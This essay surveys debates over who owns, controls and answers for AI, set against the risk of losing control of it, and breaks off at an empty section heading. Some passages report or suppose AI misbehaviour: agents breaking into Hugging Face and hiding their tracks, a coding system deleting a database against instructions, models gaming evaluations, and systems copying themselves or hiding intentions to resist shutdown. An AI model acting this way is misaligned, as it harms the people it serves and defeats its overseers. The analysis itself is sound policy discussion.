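# Who owns, controls and answers for AI, and how these questions compare with the risk of losing control of it

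## What ownership, control, accountability and loss of control mean

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an opinion article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that the short-term impact of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on who controls it, whereas the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". AI policy still divides roughly along that line. Some people want governments to deal first with who owns and directs the systems that companies and public bodies already use, and who answers for the harm those systems do. Others worry more that future systems will escape everyone's control. The two concerns compete for limited legislative time, research money and regulators' staff. Part of the disagreement arises because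 people use the same words to mean different things.

### Two meanings of control

The 2014 remark uses "control" in two senses. "Who controls it" is about which people have power over AI. For a commercial AI system, that mostly means corporate control, the legal power to direct a company's decisions through shares, board seats or contracts. "Whether it can be controlled at all" is about technical control, the practical ability to make an AI system do what its operators intend, and to correct or stop it.

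A company can have one without the other. Its shareholders may control its board, and the board its engineers, while the engineers run a model that sometimes fails to follow instructions. Even if a model always follows instructions, there is still the question of whether the person giving them should be. The first half of the remark also assumes technical control, since who controls a system matters only if somebody does.

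Ownership is legal title to an asset, which gives the owner the right to use it, keep others from using it and sell it. The asset might be a share in an AI company, a chip, a dataset or a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Ownership usually brings corporate control, but a founder with special voting shares can own a small part of a company and outvote everyone else, and an investor can hold a large stake without a seat on the board. Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military power in so few hands that others can no longer check it.

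*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) takes its definition of accountability from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. By this definition, publishing a long safety document does not make a company accountable if nobody can do anything about what the document contains. Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal duty to compensate for harm or to face a penalty for it. A chief executive whose board dismisses her over a failed product has been accountable to the board, whether or not anyone is liable to the customers.

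### Who stands behind a customer-service agent

Suppose an airline puts an AI agent on its website. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. This one can look up bookings, move passengers to other flights and issue refunds. The airline rents access to the agent's model from a developer (the firm that builds a model), which makes the airline the deployer (the firm that puts the model to use).

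Many more organisations are involved in such a product than a passenger would guess. *AI Supply Chains (2025)* counts at least four participants in a healthcare app whose maker adapts another firm's language model. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents for links among AI organisations, and mapped about 9,700 organisations. Their map is incomplete because such documents don't show private deals.

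The chip companies are furthest from the passenger. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chips, a firm such as TSMC manufactures them, and a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services typically buys them and rents out computing time. The cloud provider therefore owns the machines the agent runs on. It has considerable leverage because it can raise its prices or cut a customer off, but it does not write the agent's replies to passengers. It ordinarily answers for outages, security failures and broken contracts, while chip makers answer for defective chips.

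The developer owns the weights and usually keeps them private. The airline's software sends requests over the internet to a named model, so the developer can alter, replace or retire the model behind that name. Facchini measured the effect of such changes by running the same experiment three times over 13 months. In each round, Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A year after the September 2025 round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium it gave them had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and they missed their own deadline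 in both cases that Facchini could check.

This test covered a handful of models in one artificial setting, so the exact effect sizes don't carry over to airlines, but the mechanism does. An airline that tests its agent for unfair treatment in January may be running a different model by June without having changed anything itself. An airline can avoid this by downloading a model with openly published weights and running it on its own servers, where nobody else can replace it.

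The airline owns the website, the customer records and the contract with the passenger. It can decide which tools the agent may use and whether a human must approve a refund, and it can switch the agent off. It can also write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. But *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add such instructions and can see only its own. Passengers will still turn to the airline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the company's policy did not allow.

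The user owns an account and can change little beyond the wording of a request. Users answer for their own misuse, such as tricking the agent into giving an undeserved refund. The agent can also affect third parties, such as a traveller whose seat it gives to someone else. Accountability is supposed to exist for people like this traveller, who owns nothing in the chain, cannot change any of it and answers for nothing.

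So the airline is the easiest party to hold to account, but a company that the passenger has never dealt with has much of the power to change the agent. Facchini thinks that accountability normally rests on the unstated assumption that whoever has to explain a system also decides when it changes, and that this assumption does not hold for rented models. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)*, firms along the chain also keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. It would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible while also looking at the firms that shaped the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)*, a proposal for new legal infrastructure, puts more weight on the limits of the downstream firm's role. It says that recording a company as owner of the deployed system does not in itself make the company responsible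 for layers that it cannot control.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when an AI system crosses borders. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing (2026)* describes a child-welfare model that was documented in one jurisdiction, trained in another and affects children in a third. Each party "can truthfully say the obligation belongs to someone else". Investment adds a further complication, because investors own parts of these firms without being part of the technical chain. Cen and colleagues describe loops in which one company invests in another, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. How courts should divide liability among all these parties is disputed.

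### When nobody is in control

Every party in the airline example could stop the agent or find someone who can. Loss of control means that this is no longer true. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

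Loss of control would require three conditions at once. An AI system would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It would need a propensity to use them against human control. And someone would have to deploy it where it had the access to do damage. A person could create this propensity by instructing the system to undermine control, but Bengio and colleagues say the more common worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In one small example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach the location instead of the coin, and nobody could have known this from its performance in training.

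Bengio and colleagues contrast a customer-service chatbot with deployments that are more worrying because they give the AI system more access. A system with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, which a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do. In February 2026, some months before that summer's agent incidents, they judged overall that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at a level that would allow loss of control.

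Other definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a real incident, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this incident, but the Safety Report's does not, because the company easily regained control.

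Their answer, in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. (Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour.) They grade events by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. This gives three bands:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain, like the wiped database. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government used in 2011 for a cyberattack of national significance.
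- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, possibly at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The vocabulary is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. They used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so both axes of their chart show the same measurement. The scale is logarithmic. A scenario's score is 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62 out of 100. The least costly scenario is above that line, at about $30 billion, so none of the 12 falls in the Deviation band. Apollo Research itself calls the boundaries approximate.

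Chin and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which is that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a person or institution must be able to choose and revise its goals, sense what is happening and act on it, and absorb disturbances. The people and systems working for it must also work toward roughly the same ends.

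Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Fake evidence is easy to generate and hard to check, so enough of it could stop a court from establishing facts reliably. Mass-produced papers do the same to scientific journals. Chin and colleagues also cite the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna cut its workforce, but later admitted it had gone too far and resumed hiring. In their view, the company had given up some of its own capacity to deal with customers.

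They add that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. Air Canada, for example, lost control of a discount but not of the airline. A government that uses obedient AI to restrict its citizens' freedoms gains control at their expense, so corporate control and its political equivalents are also part of the subject.

This definition is so broad that a regulator could hardly use it to decide when to declare an emergency. Chin and colleagues apply it to skidding trucks and the *Titanic*, and they accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Bengio and colleagues avoid this breadth by considering only "active" loss of control. They set aside a "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. Policy debate mostly follows the narrower usage.

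### Three distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

People often call the accountability questions near-term and loss of control long-term. These labels conflate when a harm occurs, how severe it is, and whether people or AI systems cause it. This can mislead, because the three don't always go together.

| Case | When | How severe | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch authorities wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud after an AI system flags them | 2013–2019 | Grave for the families, limited in scale | People relying on a faulty system |
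| A coding system wipes a production database against instructions | Already happened | Minor | The system |
| A novice makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | Possibly soon | Catastrophic | A person |
| A small group uses obedient AI to entrench its power | Unknown | Extreme, perhaps permanent | People |
| Misaligned systems escape oversight and humanity dies out | Unknown | Extinction | The systems |

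Weapons are the clearest example of this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build weapons. This concern is current and the harm would be catastrophic, but the AI would be doing exactly what a person asked. The 2014 article had already listed autonomous weapons under the near term.

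Cause is the hardest column to fill in. Chin and colleagues class the Dutch scandal as misalignment because the system flagged people by features that its operators should not have wanted it to use. One could as easily blame the officials who acted on the flags. Even when people agree on every fact, those who think mainly about accountability will tend to find the cause in the officials' actions, and those who think mainly about technical control will tend to find it in the system.

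### How the concerns became rivals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The letter also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also signed.

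The sentence dealt only with existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and called for it to be a priority. It did not mention systemic bias, misinformation or cyberattacks, though it did not deny that AI was already doing harm. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called those three risks important and urgent, and said that societies could manage several risks at once.

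The signatures made things worse, because people who wanted AI companies to answer for their products now saw the heads of those companies warning about something else. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that the people raising the alarm about AI's agency had put billions of dollars into the industry. Critics at Human Rights Watch and elsewhere wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks, and some commentators suspected a public-relations exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. These objections led to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI draws concern or resources away from present harms. The signatories included Russell and Tegmark, who had expressed both concerns in one sentence in 2014.

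Two years later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) made the argument explicitly about resources. It welcomed policymakers' turn away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit and advised them and AI researchers to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent harms. Part of its case was that progress in AI had slowed, but Bengio and colleagues recorded continued gains over 2025. The point about limited resources doesn't depend on the pace of progress in the same way, although faster progress shortens the time for which work on existential risk could safely be delayed.

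## The case for putting accountability for deployed systems first

In 2025 Brookings based its argument on the scarcity of attention. That September, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, made a more philosophical case for the same priority. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how two schools of thought, effective altruism and longtermism, rank them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the idea that the effects of present actions on the far future should dominate decisions. Both have influenced how funders and governments think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would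 exceed human abilities in most domains.

### AlgorithmWatch's objections

Loi and colleagues begin with technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people choose. In their account, people start to treat speculation that AGI may arrive as a certainty, and every other policy has to fit around it. Governments stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits, and ask only how to align the coming superintelligence. As examples, Loi and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and the effective altruists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business could go on as usual only if current trends in AI came to a halt. Some executives expect AI to help develop fusion power and so make up for the energy it uses. Loi and colleagues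 ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or does nothing about the water that data centres consume.

The charge fits Altman better than it fits many of the people who fear AI. People can forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes and still believe that somebody can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate development, which would be pointless if AGI were inevitable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a MIRI text with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They see determinism in all three traditions, including that of the critics, some of whom imply that AI's harms are so deeply embedded that governing them is futile. But they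 examined only one text from each tradition, and in the critics' text, Gebru's institute says that people can reshape or refuse AI.

Loi and colleagues call the use of made-up-looking numbers in moral argument "false precision." Anyone can check the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but the probability that human-level AI arrives by 2030 comes from asking AI scientists for their personal judgments. Multiplying that probability by the number of people who may ever live produces a figure that looks like a measurement but isn't one.

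Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. They describe a longer route to collapse, in which human rights violations might erode democracy, weakened democracies might fail to coordinate, and this failure might leave countries unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as misalignment and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that the claim of bias needs empirical research. It also rests on a subjective probability of the sort they object to, since nobody has observed how often either route ends in collapse.

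Their next objection is that worrying about extinction is less neutral than it appears. A policy against extinction can seem neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, whereas people disagree about where to build data centres or how much surveillance to accept. But the calculation behind the policy includes only what people can quantify, which makes it easy to include trillions of future lives and very hard to include dignity or justice. Some people hold that rights are side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person however much others would benefit. That belief cannot be expressed as a quantity, so the method excludes their position from the start.

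Better estimates could resolve the objection about precision, but not this one. Still, it applies less often than Loi and colleagues suggest, because most measures against catastrophe, such as testing a frontier model before release, violate nobody's rights. It would apply in full if a government excused a company from discrimination law because the company's alignment research was so important.

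Loi and colleagues think that the two concerns are compatible in themselves, and that accountability work and long-term safety research could inform each other. An investigator who finds out why a deployed agent ignored its limits, for example, has learned something useful about loss of control. But they think this exchange fails as long as longtermists treat existential risk as belonging to a higher category. In their words, "one framework is designed to override the other". They blame calculations that run over endless future generations, cost-benefit analysis with no place for rights, and formal decision theory that hides how speculative its inputs are. They add that longtermists also have the money, such as the $336 million that they say the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research.

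### What a 1% chance amounts to

Loi and colleagues are right that, with a large enough future population, almost any claim about extinction overrides almost any present need. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, an effect too small for anyone ever to detect. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the policy saves 8.2 lives in expectation, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. If we add a future population of 100 trillion, the same policy saves about 100,000 lives in expectation, and so ranks above a programme that would certainly save 90,000 people from a faulty medical system.

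The case for paying attention to extinction doesn't depend on the 100 trillion, however. Even counting only people alive now, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Germany. Loi and colleagues also use 1% as their example, but they use it to show how future generations outweigh the present one.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this argument about government policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Like AlgorithmWatch, they worry that the longtermist argument would have people alive today accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk, and they think a democratic government cannot base its policy on that. They propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which puts a price on lowering people's risk of death. They conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing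 catastrophes than they do, and that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, and counting only the country's 340 million or so inhabitants, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths and be worth about $3.4 trillion. Lowering the chance by only 0.001 points would still be worth $34 billion.

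This largely answers the complaint about overriding, because present harms and extinction are now measured in the same units and neither automatically takes priority. The next billion dollars should go wherever it prevents more harm. It doesn't answer the complaint about rights, which Loi and colleagues also raise against cost-benefit analysis.

Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. Hinton has estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That would mean between 820 million and 1.64 billion expected deaths. Loi and colleagues cite a 2021 draft report that put existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% while stressing how uncertain this was. If the true figure is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,200. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates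 are too unreliable to inform policy because there is no set of similar past cases from which to work out a frequency. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title uses the slang for these estimates, recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind them.

This is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but a poor reason to use zero. A minister who is 90% sure that the alarm is groundless, and gives a 10% chance to Hinton's lower figure of 10% being right, has an overall estimate of 1%. To bring it down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that Hinton is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with saying that nobody knows.

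Uncertainty about what a policy would achieve weakens the expected-value argument more. The $3.4 trillion figure holds only if a programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the evidence for any such effect is at least as weak as the evidence for the 1%. A policy may also cause deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to help humanity survive pandemics, asteroid strikes and famines than to destroy it, so slowing it down would also have expected deaths. Expected-value reasoning therefore firmly supports research and cheap precautions, but gives much weaker support to halting the field.

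### Who gains from talk of extinction

Loi and colleagues make a political objection as well as philosophical ones. They think longtermists have settled on risks that threaten no current business model. Investors can be comfortable either way, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if losing control of it drives humanity extinct. A company can also present its safety research as evidence of responsibility while neglecting harms that would cost money to fix, such as products that manipulate their users' emotions.

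Critics made the charge more angrily in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until it disappears. OpenAI described the break-in as a warning shot for the world. Houser argues that the company was presenting itself as having discovered a mysterious creature and needing resources to rein it in, when it should have admitted to building a weapon and committing a crime with it. She accepts that the technology is dangerous. The South African news site ITWeb carried a calmer version of the argument, which was that people gave the agents their permissions and operating conditions, so saying that a system has "gone rogue" turns a failure of design or oversight into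 a story about a machine.

Others worry about what the debate leaves out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, had already complained that those who call superintelligence inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe from it.

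The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, applies the same suspicion to much more than extinction. In the institute's *Press Archives* for autumn 2026, fellow Aya Ibrahim responded to the software company Palantir's hiring of a former senator by warning that technology companies will go to great lengths to avoid accountability. Kate Brennan dismissed a political essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer as advocacy for the company's own benefit. Alli Finn objected to a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit that would let signatories choose their own steps, saying, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework." These objections concern companies' power over the rules, and they would stand even if AI were no more dangerous than ordinary software. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, calls the claims about extinction unsubstantiated and points to the established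 field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods.

The charge of self-interest has some merit, but it supports less than the critics want. A claim that is convenient for a company can still be true, and not all the professors who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were selling AI. Extinction warnings can also lead to demands that directly threaten the companies' business model. Common Dreams reports that in November 2026 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari cited the warnings of AI engineers and scientists when she called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Houser suggests that a slowdown might suit certain companies by giving them more time to raise revenue before they go public. That may be true, but if racing ahead and slowing down both count as signs of self-interest, nothing the companies do could count against the charge.

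A company's own warnings can even make it easier to hold to account. *Product liability*, an editorial in DT Next, explains that US companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known of the danger their products posed. An executive who has publicly warned of catastrophe would struggle to claim ignorance of the danger. *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, uses the warnings in much this way, accusing companies of recklessness because they understand the dangers better than anyone and keep giving their agents more access.

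### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at similar priorities without accusing anyone of bad faith. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, contrasts their view with treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats valid things to worry about and says he is glad that people study them.

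Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because a new method has to become a product and organisations have to rearrange their work before the product changes much. They expect this to take decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They admit they may be wrong, so they want policy that does well either way. *AI as Normal Technology*, in the version published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

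In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify which interventions they oppose. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons needed such measures, which were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck. They think restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability by a few months at most, and that governments seeking a longer delay would end up licensing models and controlling what researchers may publish. They do accept some measures taken before harm occurs. Voluntary testing before release is low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders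 time to prepare.

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with criminals who misuse AI. That summer's incidents involved companies' own agents, and in September they revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They now say they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

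These are substantial concessions. Slow adoption protects the public from harms that come with widespread use, but an agent that breaks out during a test does its damage before anyone has adopted it. The mistake about basic precautions supports the case for accountability, since companies evidently needed more pressure than they were under, but it also supports the case for governments acting before something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents fit their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

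*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by a writer who considers progress on alignment urgent, suggests that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't refute the essay, just as a profit motive for warning about extinction doesn't refute the warnings.

### What they would have governments do

Some of the most specific proposals come from people who think existing law already covers much of the problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could slow down together. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects this as self-regulation. She recalls that Meta took up self-governance around 2018 and that jury trials later showed it had concealed evidence of harm to children. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt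 like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) compares an AI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system with telephone outages that cut people off from emergency services, for which nobody blamed the computers.

| Source | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Loi and colleagues | Assess effects on fundamental rights, include affected communities in decisions, and build guardrails for an uncertain future |
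| AI Now Institute | Rely on established methods of risk assessment, and not on companies' judgments of themselves |
| AI as Normal Technology | Make companies liable for their agents, set standards for how they organise themselves, and invest in technical control and in defences against specific risks |
| Khan | Enforce existing law now, against executives personally where they broke it; consider mandatory tests, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies |
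| Crooked Timber | Hold the user and the company each liable for the full loss when nobody can tell which was at fault |
| DT Next | Clarify how liability law applies to AI, and consider holding companies liable even where they could not have known of the danger |
| ITWeb | Require independent tests, incident reports and consequences for preventable failures |

The list contains real disagreements. Khan would consider breaking up companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose in either of their 2026 essays. Despite its impatient tone toward "doomers", the Persuasion article on superintelligence calls for experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Compulsory approval is close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

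Many accountability measures would also help against loss of control, which requires an AI to have certain capabilities, a propensity to use them and access. Crooked Timber expects that companies facing the full cost of their agents' mistakes would take away many of the agents' powers, such as logging in with passwords or making payments. That would reduce the agents' access, whatever the companies believe about superintelligence. Independent tests and incident reports would also help, by revealing dangerous capabilities or propensities early. A court awards damages only after the harm, so liability prevents harm only if companies fear the award enough to take care beforehand. People who put loss of control first reply that liability fails for a catastrophe that leaves no court to award damages.

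## The case for putting loss of control first

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and the company that might cause it is worth $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $10 billion. The company would save money by refusing a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 billion in expected harm. If the disaster left no courts, the company would not expect to pay even the $10 billion.

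People who put loss of control first build on this weakness. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers may soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend.
3. Once people lose control of such a system, they may never regain it.
4. Institutions that act after harm has occurred cannot correct a permanent failure.

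Together these points support the claim that governments should deal with loss of control before other AI problems, even equally large ones, because most of the others leave somebody able to put things right later. Many ordinary harms are permanent for the people who suffer them. Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud cannot get back the years they lost. But the Dutch state could still investigate, pay compensation and change its methods. The argument for putting loss of control first is about failures that would take away that ability.

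### How well the premises hold up

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for the first premise in a post on X on 22 November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, models began to excel at an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Less than two years later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof has passed several computer checks. Wang considers AI research much easier than proving the hypothesis, so he expects models to automate that research and then improve themselves. This process, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

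The inference from mathematics to AI research is weak. A computer can check a proof, but testing an idea about how to train a model often takes an expensive experiment. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps, along with know-how in particular fields and what he calls plumbing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect work of roughly this kind to take decades. They disagree with Wang more about how long the remaining work will take than about what it is.

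Anthropic has more direct evidence. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) adds that, by a November measure, the company was iterating on models at twice its historical rate. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a model can write nearly all the code while people still make the decisions that limit progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research. This supports the word "may" in the first premise, but not a stronger claim.

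The second premise has wider support. Engineers produce a model's behaviour by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, so when the model misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to find and fix. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Testing doesn't fully make up for this. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release.

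The problem may still be solved in time. Amodei thinks that developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes, more specifically, using well-aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keeping the well-aligned ones ahead. thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Barak also expects people to lose control quickly if the industry continues on its current path.

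On the third premise, a company could switch the system off if it ran only on the company's own servers, but not if it had copied itself to machines that nobody had identified, or had hidden its intentions until it was strong enough to resist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. People could probably recover from that at great cost, so by Apollo Research's grading it would be bounded loss of control. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve. Permanent loss of control depends on that growth, and nobody has observed a case of it.

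Irreversibility also changes how risks add up. Suppose each new generation of frontier models brings a 1% chance of permanent loss of control. The chance of getting through 50 generations safely is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of disaster. If failures were reversible, the first one would lead to repairs and later generations would be safer. The calculation assumes that nobody learns from the generations that go well or from minor accidents. Amodei seems to think people can learn from accidents, since he wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are much less hopeful. They argue that lessons from systems too weak to overpower humanity may fail on the first system strong enough to do so, and that there would be no second attempt. I doubt anyone can settle this in advance, and much of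 the disagreement about how drastic policy should be stems from this question.

The fourth premise is true of damages but less true of accountability in general. An opinion article in the Mail & Guardian points out that conscience, social pressure, law and punishment restrain people but don't apply directly to an autonomous system. The article proposes starting accountability before deployment, with capability tests, independent audits and incident reporting. Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to liability. The premise is therefore an argument against relying on courts alone, but not against accountability.

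### Why ownership might not matter

If a government bought a frontier laboratory outright, it would receive any misalignment along with the model weights. Its ministers could order the engineers to shut the model down, but that would not stop any copies running on computers that nobody could find. Shareholders, staff or a charity would face the same problem if they owned the laboratory, because control of the company is of little use without technical control of the model.

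This claim only applies after people have lost control, when a new owner could not steer a system that no longer follows instructions. Until then, owners decide how fast to train models, how much to test them and whether to stop, and a different owner might refuse to build such a system. In the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the 2023 pause letter asks about loss of control of civilisation and then immediately says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

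### Halt, prohibit, oversee or slow down

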